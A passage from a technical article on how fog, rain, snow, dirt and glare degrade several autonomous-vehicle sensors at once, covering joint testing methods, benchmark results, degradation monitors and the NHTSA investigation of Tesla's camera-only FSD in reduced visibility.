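of road users, about twice as many as if it had always used radar and lidar. If instead it brakes whenever either channel requests it, and the misses are independent within the fog, it misses 10 percent of 0.5 percent, or 0.05 percent. The p² argument needs this second rule. With a chooser, one bad channel and one bad choice are enough for a failure.

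However, if the car brakes when either channel requests it, the false alarms from both add up. If each channel requests braking for a phantom object once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes for one about once in 500. The paper describes such braking as uncomfortable but not dangerous, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance. It also notes that people often follow too closely, so the safety calculation should include phantom braking.

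The system can't be more reliable than its arbiter. If the two channels fail together once in 100 million hours, but the arbiter wrongly suppresses a braking request once in a million hours, the car fails about once in 990,000 hours, and almost all the benefit of the second channel is gone. This is a good reason to keep the arbiter simple. A rule that applies the stronger of two braking requests needs very little code, and engineers can run it on duplicated hardware and analyse its faults under ISO 26262. If a learned network weighs the channels instead, engineers can't analyse it nearly as thoroughly, and fog could mislead it along with the sensors.

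An arbiter can settle conflicting braking requests by taking the stronger one, but this rule doesn't work for steering. If the camera channel detects no car in the left lane but the radar-lidar channel detects one, neither request is stronger. The arbiter can forbid the lane change and brake in the lane, which is usually the safer error. In dense fog, though, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle that the next vehicle has to detect.

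## Testing the fused system when several sensors degrade at once

Most tests of these fusion designs degraded one sensor and left the others clean. Such tests can show whether a network depends too heavily on one sensor, but not how it handles a common cause that degrades several at once.

A system can pass tests that degrade each sensor separately and still fail when both degrade at once. Under the simplified rule for the van, the network reports the van when 0.3 c + 0.7 l exceeds 0.5, where c and l are the strengths of the camera and lidar evidence. If a test cuts only the camera's evidence to 0.4, the sum is 0.82 and the network still detects the van. If it cuts only the lidar's evidence to 0.4, the sum is 0.58, which is also enough. In fog that cuts both to 0.4, the sum is 0.4 and the network misses the van.

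Single-sensor tests also cover few of the possible states. If a camera, a lidar and a radar can each be clean or degraded to one of three levels, there are 64 combinations. One is completely clean, nine degrade a single sensor, and the other 54 degrade two or three. Testers don't need to cover all 54, because weather produces only some of them. Fog, for instance, never blinds the radar while leaving the camera clear. The tracing table lists the combinations that can occur.

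### A joint test procedure

1. Choose the conditions. Take every row of the tracing table with serious effects on two or more sensors, and add the rows for combinations such as rain at night. Include conditions outside the operational design domain, for at least as long as the car needs to notice them and respond.
2. Define each condition in physical units, such as visibility, rain rate or the thickness of a water film, and derive every sensor's degradation from that one number. In fog, the visibility fixes the extinction coefficient, which gives the loss for both the camera and the lidar. An engineer who picks a "severe" setting separately for each sensor may combine thick fog in the images with thin fog in the point cloud.
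3. Run the same scene clean, then with each sensor degraded alone, then with all of them degraded. The single-sensor runs serve as controls. If they pass and the joint run fails, the sensors were covering for each other and the condition has removed the cover.
4. Raise the severity until the system fails, and report that level. An average over severities can hide it: scores of 80, 80, 78, 60 and 12 percent average a respectable 62.
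5. Vary the duration. Tracking software may bridge a two-second gap, so a short burst tests the tracker and a 30-second one tests detection. Fog that thickens over ten minutes is a separate case from a fog bank that the car enters in one second.
6. For every road user, record which channels missed it and whether the fused output missed it too. Record false objects as well, and what the vehicle did: its speed, when it braked and whether it handed over to the driver. A miss at 15 km/h may be harmless where the same miss at 100 km/h is fatal.

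### What each kind of test gets wrong

| Method | Main strength | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded road data | Real weather reaches every sensor at the same moment | Severe weather is rare and comes with different scenes; the recorded car can't react to a new system's mistakes |
| Fog or rain chamber | Repeatable weather that reaches every sensor | Short distances, artificial droplets, little traffic |
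| Test track | The actual car brakes and steers | Sprinklers wet a short strip, fog drifts, and dummies replace people |
| Simulation | The car reacts, and any combination is possible | Each sensor model leaves out whatever its developers left out |
| Faults injected into recordings | The same scene with and without the fault | Severities may not match between sensors; the recorded car can't react |

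A fog chamber can match the visibility of natural fog with droplets of a different size. The light a droplet blocks is proportional to the square of its diameter, the water it holds to the cube, and the radar energy it returns to the sixth power. At the same visibility, fog with droplets twice as wide therefore holds twice as much water and returns 16 times as much radar energy. This hardly matters for radar, because fog returns so little energy in either case. Droplet size matters more for a thermal camera, which detects wavelengths close to the size of the droplets and so may do noticeably better or worse in a chamber than in natural fog of the same visibility.

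The short length of a fog chamber is a bigger problem, because it makes cameras, lidar and radar all look better than they would be on the road. An object 20 metres away in 50-metre fog loses the same share of its light as an object 40 metres away in 100-metre fog, but the nearer object is twice as wide in the camera image. Before fog losses, its lidar echo is also four times as strong and its radar echo 16 times. Chamber recordings therefore work best as a supplement to road data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes a dataset that uses them this way, with about 12,000 samples plus 1,500 from a fog chamber.

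Simulation and injection can both apply weather inconsistently across sensors. Simulated data that leave the radar clean in fog, like FogDrive's, can't test how fog affects the radar. Software that adds fog to the images but not to the point cloud in effect tests a blocked camera. Every sensor's model should use the same visibility value, and simulated rain should include water on the radar's cover as well as in the air.

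It makes sense to use injected faults for the many runs that need few resources, and simulation to study how the vehicle responds. Testers can then run the few worst cases on a test track and use recorded road data to check whether the injected weather resembled real weather.

### The 27-corruption benchmark

Many benchmarks test only one type of sensor. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) lists RoboBEV for cameras and Robo3D for lidar, and adds a benchmark for the two together. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) had already presented a larger benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They applied 27 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to three public datasets and tested 24 detectors. Synthetic snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight affected both the camera and the lidar, while sensor noise affected only one or the other.

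The table shows average precision for cars on the corrupted version of KITTI, a German dataset, averaged over the five severity levels. PV-RCNN uses only lidar. EPNet and Focals Conv combine lidar with a camera.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | PV-RCNN | EPNet | Focals Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian noise | Lidar | 65.1% | 60.9% | 82.1% |
| Gaussian noise | Camera | not affected | 80.6% | 81.0% |
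| Strong sunlight | Both | 79.9% | 69.7% | 81.0% |
| Fog | Both | 79.5% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| Rain | Both | 51.6% | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| Snow | Both | 52.4% | 34.6% | 34.8% |

Testing Focals Conv with noise on one sensor at a time could make it seem more robust than it is. It lost at most 5 points in those tests but 41 points in fog. PV-RCNN, which used only the foggy point clouds, scored 35 points higher than Focals Conv, so those point clouds evidently still contained most of the cars.

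Fog and noise degrade sensor data in different ways, so part of the gap may not be due to the number of sensors affected. But Dong and colleagues also applied noise to both of Focals Conv's sensors at once. Its accuracy fell further than with noise on only one sensor, to below that of lidar-only detectors, which camera noise doesn't affect.

Fusion did much better on the corrupted nuScenes data. In fog, BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 54.1 percent but still beat the best lidar-only detector, CenterPoint, which fell from 59.3 to 43.8, and the best camera-only detector, BEVFormer, which fell from 41.7 to 32.8. Other fused networks sometimes scored lower than CenterPoint. In snow, FUTR3D scored 52.7 percent and CenterPoint 55.9. When errors in the car's estimated motion distorted the point clouds, TransFusion scored 9.0 percent and CenterPoint 11.0.

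Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors were more robust on nuScenes because its training data include real bad weather such as rain. The scoring probably matters too, because KITTI requires a predicted box to overlap the real car by 70 percent, while nuScenes checks only the distance between their centres, so a badly fitting box can still count as correct.

The benchmark does not fully meet the requirement that all sensors face the same physical condition. Its lidar fog follows a physical model, with visibility falling from 600 metres at the mildest level to 50 metres at the most severe, but its camera fog uses presets from a general image-editing library that don't correspond to any particular visibility. The heaviest rain is only about 7 millimetres per hour.

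The score of BEVFormer, which uses cameras, fell to 25.0 percent in synthetic rain. In real nuScenes recordings of rain it scored 44.0 percent, slightly more than the 41.0 percent it scored in sunshine. For CenterPoint, which uses lidar, the synthetic and real rain scores were within 2 points of each other. The synthetic rain was therefore fairly realistic for the lidar but far too harsh for the camera, so it exaggerates how badly the two sensors do together.

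Researchers still use these tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates its detector on all 27 corruptions. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* uses rain, fog and strong sunlight, and reports the average over the five severities as its main result. This average is convenient for ranking detectors, but an assessor needs the five separate scores.

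### Real weather on K-Radar

K-Radar was recorded in real weather. The scores that Lin and colleagues collected include single-sensor detectors, so readers can check whether fusion beats each sensor alone. The scores are again for saloon cars seen from above. RTNH has a radar version and a lidar version, each using only that sensor, and the other three networks combine the two.

| Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
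|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only (RTNH) | 35.8% | 44.8% | 30.2% | 34.5% | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| Lidar only (RTNH) | 65.4% | 83.8% | 73.7% | 48.8% | 78.5% | 48.1% |
| InterFusion | 70.5% | 81.8% | 67.2% | 33.9% | 62.9% | 46.0% |
| 3D-LRF | 72.3% | 86.6% | 76.6% | 47.5% | 79.6% | 64.1% |
| L4DR | 76.8% | 89.7% | 78.2% | 59.3% | 80.9% | 53.8% |

InterFusion beat both single sensors in normal weather and lost to lidar alone in all five kinds of bad weather. In sleet and snow it also scored below radar alone. Someone who chose it for its normal-weather score would have made the car worse in exactly the conditions that the second sensor was for. (InterFusion is a much smaller network than RTNH, which may explain some of this. On a stricter measure that includes the object's height, it lost to lidar only in sleet and light snow.)

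The newer networks mostly scored higher than any of their sensors did alone. In heavy snow, L4DR fell slightly below radar alone, but only on this measure, which ignores height. When height is included, L4DR scored 37.0 percent and radar alone scored 6.4 percent, because the radar located cars on the ground fairly well but fitted their bounding boxes badly.

The radar row also gives a rough control for scene difficulty. Snow can't improve a radar, yet the radar's score rose from 35.8 percent in normal weather to 55.1 percent in heavy snow. The cars in the heavy-snow recordings must therefore be easier to detect, perhaps because they are closer. The lidar's score fell 17 points even so, which means the loss caused by snow is probably larger. All five detectors scored higher in fog than in normal weather, so K-Radar's fog column doesn't prove that any of them works in fog.

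Scores for rare weather are also unstable. 3D-LRF scores 64.1 percent in heavy snow in the table, but Park and colleagues' reproduction of the same design scored 36.0. This 28-point difference between two versions of one network is larger than most of the differences between networks. An assessor should train the candidate several times and report the spread of its scores.

Lin and colleagues also gave the single-sensor detectors separate experts for each kind of weather, which makes the comparison fairer. On a looser measure, the radar version then scored 64.4 percent in normal weather and 65.0 in heavy snow. L4DR, the fused system, fell from 84.2 percent to 64.0 with the same experts, so in heavy snow it was no better at finding cars than the radar alone, although it still placed their boxes more accurately. Adding camera features to the fused system changed its score by less than a point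 in fog, rain, sleet and snow. Fusion clearly helped in sleet, where L4DR scored 72.9 percent, the radar 64.0 and the lidar 56.2.

The clearest evidence of a common cause comes from Park and colleagues, who sorted the recordings by how much the weather blocked the camera. L4DR and 3D-LRF use no camera data, yet both scored lower when snow, rain or fog blocked the camera's whole view than when its image was clear. L4DR fell from 77.0 to 59.0 percent, and 3D-LRF from 68.8 to 38.8 percent. The weather that blocked the camera had evidently degraded the lidar and radar as well, although differences between the scenes may account for part of the drop. Covering the camera on a dry day would not reveal this loss, because the lidar and radar would be unaffected.

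### Damaged sensors on complete vehicles

Detection scores don't measure what a car does with bad data. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Transportation's safety regulator, tested individual sensors and then complete vehicles. It covered lasting damage and deposits, not fog or rain.

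The team imitated dirt and damage by placing samples of low, medium and high severity in front of the sensors. For cameras and lidars they used acrylic sheets, sandblasted to imitate scratches and pitting or coated with silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. For radars they used plastic panels with materials such as blacktop, spruce needles and the filler and mesh of a bad bumper repair. One car carried two cameras, five radars and four lidars, which recorded simultaneously as the car weaved behind a target vehicle or changed its distance from it. Satellite positioning supplied the true distances.

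Every kind of degradation affected the signal, but by very different amounts. Sandblasting weakened the response of cameras and lidars. Road grime and improper repairs considerably reduced range and the number of points returned. The sealant did less harm, and in some cases it may have strengthened the signal by acting as a lens.

In some runs the degraded sensor's measurements became less uncertain. Stowe and colleagues think the layer filtered out weak echoes and left only the strongest ones from the target vehicle. A test that measures only how precisely a sensor locates an object could therefore rate a dirty sensor above a clean one, so it also has to count the objects the sensor no longer detects.

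When sensors were degraded on complete vehicles, some features shut down, some performed worse, and some were unaffected. The outcome depended on how the system processed the signals and how much redundancy it had. Several manufacturers had said that they switch off an assistance feature when a health check finds degraded performance, and the limited vehicle tests supported this, especially for collision warning and automatic braking.

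A shutdown keeps bad data from affecting the brakes, but it also leaves the driver without emergency braking on a salty winter road. A result of "no effect" may mean that another sensor took over, that the target was so close and large that even a badly degraded sensor could find it, or that the feature barely used the degraded sensor. Only a record of each channel's detections can distinguish these explanations.

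The study is good evidence that a vehicle's design determines how it responds to a degraded sensor. It is weaker evidence about common causes of failure, because the radar samples and the optical samples used different materials. Simulating a layer of slush across the whole front of a car would require applying one material to every sensor at the same time.

### Injecting faults into all three sensors

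Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 routines for degrading sensor recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Thirty-four of the routines imitate environmental causes, and the rest cover hardware, calibration, software and interacting faults. Faults with a graded effect come in four severities, from mild to extreme. The software applies each fault to a burst of consecutive frames and logs the fault, its severity and the random seed for every frame, so another team can reproduce the test exactly.

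Nine of the routines, three per sensor, cover what the team calls synergistic faults, in which separate causes interact. A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light along the crack. A lidar with an unstable scanning mechanism develops shifting blind spots in fog, which are hard to tell from ordinary gaps in the scene. Heat can bend a radar's packaging and turn its beam, so that ghost objects from reflections move as the temperature changes. Most of these faults involve several causes acting on one sensor, whereas a common cause affects several sensors, so an engineer needs separate tests for common causes.

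The toolkit processes each sensor's recording independently and applies at most one fault to a frame, so to simulate a common cause, the engineer has to write matching plans for the three sensors. The plans have to account for each sensor's frame rate. In Boreas, the dataset that the team used for its examples, the camera and lidar record 10 frames per second and the radar 4. Six seconds of rain therefore covers 60 camera frames, 60 lidar frames and 24 radar frames. If the plans degraded 60 frames for each sensor, the radar would stay degraded for nine seconds after the other two had recovered.

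Matching the severity of faults across sensors is harder, because the routines imitate symptoms and nobody has yet calibrated their settings against degraded sensors. "Severe" rain on the camera therefore need not match "severe" rain on the radar. An engineer could adjust the settings until the output resembles Boreas's own recordings of rain and snow, but Possenti and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also mention FADE, an earlier framework that injects faults with the same environmental cause together, but only for cameras and lidars.

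The paper illustrates these faults with one frame per sensor, but it has no accuracy results yet to show how any detector performs under them. For several pictures, the team chose the most striking of 100 random patterns. The team advises treating future results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

### A worked test matrix

This matrix is for a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar, approaching at 50 km/h. The engineers inject the faults into their own clear-weather recordings.

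| Condition | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, by visibility | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
| Rain, with water on the radar's cover | 5 mm per hour, dry cover | 20 mm per hour, 0.085 mm film | 50 mm per hour, 0.4 mm film |
| Slush on the front of the car | A quarter of every sensor | Half of every sensor | All of every sensor |
| Rain at night with oncoming headlights | 5 mm per hour, one car | 20 mm per hour, one car | 20 mm per hour, a line of cars |

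Each of the 12 cells has a two-second and a 30-second version, and the engineers run each version with a stopped truck, a pedestrian, a cyclist and an empty road. That makes 96 cases, or 2,400 joint runs with 25 different recordings of each scene. Degrading each sensor alone adds 7,200 control runs, and running every recording clean adds another 100. At one minute per run, all 9,700 take about a week on one computer.

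A run counts as a miss if the fused system hasn't detected the road user by the time the car is 26 metres away, the distance it needs to stop on a damp road. Each condition has 450 joint runs with a road user and 450 control runs for each sensor. The misses might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Condition | Camera alone degraded | Lidar alone degraded | Radar alone degraded | All degraded |
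|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3 | 9 | 0 | 88 |
| Rain | 2 | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| Slush | 6 | 12 | 5 | 214 |
| Rain at night | 8 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| All | 19 | 28 | 12 | 373 |

The control runs had 59 misses in 5,400, or 1.1 percent. The joint runs had 373 in 1,800, or 21 percent. Engineers who had blocked only one sensor at a time would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about 19.

The 88 misses in the fog row should be split by visibility before anyone acts on them. If 79 occurred at 50 metres, 9 at 100 metres and none at 200 metres, a speed limit in dense fog may be enough. The slush results suggest adding washers and heaters and moving one of the sensors. The 600 joint runs on an empty road also matter because they reveal unnecessary braking, which a count of misses cannot detect.

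Replayed recordings can't show how the car would respond, so the engineers run the cases with the most misses in a simulator, where the car can brake, slow down or hand over. They repeat a few on a test track. Suppose that in the simulator the car had already slowed enough to stop in 60 of the 79 cases of dense fog. The engineers should start the repair with the 19 hazardous cases that remain.

If an improved system passes every joint run, including 450 in fog, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate in fog is about 0.7 percent. When 2 percent of encounters happen in fog, that limit corresponds to 133 misses in fog per million encounters overall. The camera and lidar in the earlier worked case missed the same road user about 100 times per million encounters, so this test can't rule out that rate. A system that misses 0.5 percent of road users in fog, as that pair did, would pass all 450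 runs about one time in ten.

The true uncertainty is greater, because the 1,800 joint runs with a road user come from only 75 different recordings. If no recording contains a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark hedge, running the recordings in more kinds of weather won't test that case. The statistics also depend on the injected fog resembling real fog, which only recordings from foggy roads can confirm.

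A pass applies only to the conditions in the test matrix, which does not include dust, low sun on a dirty windscreen, or ice that thaws into a film of water when the heater comes on. A pass at a visibility of 50 metres also gives no assurance at 30 metres, so the car still has to recognise fog thicker than any in its tests.

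## Detecting degraded sensing early enough to act

A vehicle will eventually meet conditions worse than those in its tests, so it needs a monitor, which is software that estimates how well its sensors are currently working. When the monitor detects degradation, the vehicle can clean the sensor, slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. These responses all take time, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime, so even a correct warning can come too late.

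### The time budget

Let the usable sight, d, be the distance at which the car can still reliably detect an obstacle. A car at speed v that reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a metres per second squared needs v t + v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting this equal to d gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) - a t.

Suppose fog limits usable sight to 40 metres and the road allows braking at 6 m/s². A car that brakes by itself after 0.5 seconds can travel at up to about 69 km/h and still stop within that distance. If the car relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the limit is about 42 km/h. The 2.5 seconds is an assumption, and distracted drivers may need longer.

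| Usable sight | System brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 80 m | 101 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 120 m | 126 km/h | 93 km/h |

A car that chooses its speed for automatic braking may be going too fast if it then depends on the driver to brake. At 69 km/h it covers 48 metres in the 2.5 seconds the driver takes to reach the brake, so it hits an obstacle 40 metres away before braking starts. Bad weather can also reduce grip. If a snowy road allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within 40 metres falls to 42 km/h with automatic braking and 31 km/h with the driver braking.

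These limits assume that the car has already slowed down. Suppose it enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and the distance it can usefully see suddenly drops to 40 metres. The monitor takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the fog, and the car starts braking gently, at 3 m/s², half a second later. It travels about 123 metres before it slows to 69 km/h. If the car instead alerts the driver and waits for them to brake just as gently to 42 km/h, it travels about 217 metres before it reaches that speed. The car should therefore start slowing down while it alerts the driver.

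Sometimes the driver can see an obstacle that the system can't, for instance by shading their eyes against the sun. For the car to stop in time, the alert must come at least t + v/(2a) seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed, where t is the time the driver takes to start braking, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 100 km/h, with a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to start braking and full braking at 6 m/s², that is 4.8 seconds.

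### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors calculate statistics from the sensor data. To measure sharpness, software can use the Laplace operation, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. At the edge of a dark truck, brightness might jump from 20 to 100, a difference of 80. In fog that leaves 17 percent of the contrast, the difference is only about 14. Software can also count saturated pixels, or measure contrast as the standard deviation of brightness across the image.

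In tests at a hall in Ingolstadt, Sezgin and colleagues found that measures of image sharpness and contrast can be misleading. Fog produced the least sharp daytime images, as expected, but images taken in the dark were even blurrier. Contrast was highest in daytime fog, because the fog in that hall spread brightness values over a wider range than dry air did. A monitor that used low contrast to detect fog would have rated those foggy images as the best.

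Lidar offers a more direct measure, because there is nearly always a road surface to reflect the beam. However, the number of ground returns in the hall fell in rain as well as in fog. Puddles deflect the beam, so a low count may be due to a wet road rather than to fog or rain in the air. The distance to the nearest return also helps, because that return usually comes from the ground in dry air but from a droplet just in front of the sensor in fog or rain. The average strength of the returns is a poor guide, because echoes from nearby droplets made it highest in fog.

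The team combined several of these measurements in a monitor based on fuzzy logic, whose rules can treat a reading as partly low and partly medium. An automatic search tuned the rules to match how well each sensor had detected the test car. The researchers chose fuzzy logic over a neural network because engineers can inspect the rules. The monitor rates data as good, moderate or poor. For lidar and radar, it rates each 2-metre stretch of distance separately, which comes close to estimating the sensor's usable range. In one lidar frame recorded in fog, the rating was good near the sensor and worsened with distance.

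The camera rating has no such distances. The monitor rated a daytime camera frame in fog as good, and the object detector did draw a box that fitted the test car closely. But visibility was only about 8 metres, and at that range a car that brakes by itself can't safely exceed 26 km/h, so a "good" rating could be dangerous on a main road. The paper illustrates the monitor with example frames and doesn't report how often it misses degradation or raises false alarms.

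Lens-dirt classifiers divide the image into tiles, and a network trained on labelled pictures of dirty lenses estimates what covers each one. TiledSoilingNet, for example, estimates the share of a tile that each type of dirt covers. Movement also helps to reveal dirt, because the scene changes as the car drives while a patch of mud stays on the same pixels. A tile that hasn't changed during ten seconds of driving is probably blocked, unless it shows the car's own bonnet or a clear sky.

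A monitor can also compare sensors. Suppose the camera, in clear weather, detects 95 percent of the vehicles that the radar tracks between 40 and 80 metres away. If that falls to 30 percent over the last 20 vehicles, the camera's usable range has probably shrunk to about 40 metres. This works only in traffic, and only if the weather hasn't degraded both sensors. On an empty road, the car can use a map instead. If the camera normally recognises a particular road sign from 100 metres but today only from 35, the monitor can use that distance as a measurement of the camera's current range. With a sign every 300 metres, a car at 100 km/h gets a measurement about every 11 seconds, which is too infrequent to detect a sudden fog bank in time.

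Any monitor also has to limit false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of driving minutes are foggy, and the monitor detects 95 percent of them but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres for each second of waiting. One compromise is for the car to slow slightly on weak evidence, which does little harm if the monitor is wrong, and hand over to the driver only on strong evidence.

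### When the monitor shares the camera's failure

A monitor that checks a camera using the camera's own image depends on the same lens, chip and light as the object detector, but it can still be useful. When glare from the winter sun hides a truck below it, the monitor only has to detect that part of the image is white, not find the truck. It may even work best when the glare is strongest.

Degradation is more dangerous when it affects a small but critical part of the image. At 20 pixels per degree, the rear of a truck 100 metres away covers about 1,300 pixels, less than a thousandth of a two-megapixel image, so glare can hide the truck while hardly changing the image's average sharpness. The monitor should therefore separately assess the part of the image that shows the car's path. A learned monitor may also fail at the same time as the object detector, because types of dust or glare missing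 from its training data may be missing from the detector's too.

As with two sensors, engineers therefore can't multiply the two failure rates. They have to count how often the monitor overlooks the glare when the object detector has missed a vehicle.

Information from sources other than the camera makes such joint failures less likely. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location, and a map shows where the road will turn towards the sun. Together these let the car predict possible glare minutes ahead, though not whether clouds will cover the sun. A rain sensor, a temperature and humidity sensor, and reports from other vehicles provide evidence of other conditions. Radar can reveal vehicles that the camera has missed.

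### The US investigation of Tesla

An investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, centres on late warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras and needs constant driver supervision. NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

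On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, says that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the system did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In these crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor and the object detection failed in the same crashes.

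Tesla introduced the monitor in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It started developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them.

A second document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), opened the engineering analysis and extended the concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also announced an analysis of six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

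On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any studies of how this affected drivers. A quieter alert may annoy people less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss it. NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe this claim may pay less attention in bad weather and take longer than 2.5 seconds to react.

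NHTSA also requested an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. Electrek is guessing from the document's title and acknowledges that the contents are unknown.

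Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's information requests. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests for time intervals and detection distances were still due on 12 August. The memo contains only deadlines, so it doesn't show how well the monitor works.

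These findings are still under investigation, and NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged". According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The crashes include only cases in which the driver also failed to prevent the collision, so they can't show how often the monitor warns drivers in time. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage, but not for a breakdown by weather, which is needed to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare.

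The crashes also can't show how a fused system would have performed, because the cars used only cameras. Radar would probably have received an echo from a vehicle ahead in glare, fog or dust. But the software might have ignored the echo if the vehicle was stationary, or the fusion network might have given it too little weight.

### Tesla's photon-counting update

Tesla has proposed to remedy glare by changing how its software reads the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates degradation from glare. The estimate of three crashes out of nine applies to the monitor update, not this change.

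The name suggests that the network receives brightness values from the camera chip before other software turns them into an ordinary picture. This could preserve differences in brightness that the picture loses. For example, if the chip distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture only 256, a sky at level 4,000 and a truck at 3,900 may both become pure white in the picture, while a network that reads the original values can tell them apart. If the light drives both to the chip's maximum of 4,095, the original values are identical too, and only a shorter exposure or another sensor can help. Reading the original values also cannot remove stray light or restore light scattered by fog and dust, although the finer brightness levels may preserve some faint contrast.

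The claim that photon counting eliminates degradation needs to be supported by measurements. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results in reduced visibility, and a list of the hardware and software versions that support it. The agency also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection, and to say whether it changed the degradation monitor's thresholds because of photon counting. If better cameras lead a manufacturer to make the monitor less sensitive, drivers may get fewer false alarms but may also lose some warnings they still need.

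### A checklist for any monitor

Two requests in the July letter would be useful for assessing any vehicle. NHTSA asks Tesla to divide reduced-visibility conditions into those in which the system keeps driving, those in which it hands over control, and those it can't recognise. It then asks how long each step takes. The entries below are invented and describe the car entering a fog bank at 100 km/h.

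| What to record | Example for fog with 40 m of usable sight |
|---|---|
| From the fog coming into view to the system recognising it | 1.5 s |
| From recognition to the decision to continue or disengage | 0.2 s |
| From recognition to the driver alert | 0.3 s |
| From the alert to disengagement | 8 s |
| What the vehicle does before it disengages | Brakes at 3 m/s², starting 0.5 s after recognition |
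| Maximum distance for detecting an obstacle | 150 m in clear air, 40 m in this fog |
| Maximum distance for identifying it | 90 m in clear air, 25 m in this fog |
| Accuracy of the relative speed | Within 0.5 m/s in clear air, 2 m/s in this fog |

The times have to be compared with the distances. A monitor that recognises fog in 1.5 seconds is fast enough if the fog bank is visible from 200 metres away, but not if the car meets it just over the top of a hill. The table should also give the visibility in metres.

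The letter asks for distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. An assessor should add dust, rain, snow, darkness and dirt on the sensor. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the vehicle can counteract, and its examples are rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may counteract. That is reasonable for an investigation into glare, fog and dust, but an assessor should also check what happens when the wiper is worn or the washer tank is empty.

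The conditions that the system can't recognise are the hardest to list, because the monitor gives no sign of them. Engineers can look for them in recordings where the object detector missed a road user and the monitor reported nothing. They should also count false alarms. For its investigation, NHTSA has requested the numbers of correct and false detections, and of fog, glare and dust examples in the data that Tesla used to train and test its monitors. NHTSA also counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. Without such a rule, a system that switches itself off one second before impact would have a misleadingly good record.

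### Cleaning and heating

If the monitor detects dirt, the car can try to remove it. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that an automated system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear, so its cars can continue without pulling over. Waymo's account gives no figures for how fast the system works or how often it fails.

Cleaning also helps identify the cause of the degradation. If the image improves after a wash, the problem was on the lens. If it doesn't, the likely causes are fog, dirt that the washer can't remove, or a fault, and the car should slow down instead of washing again.

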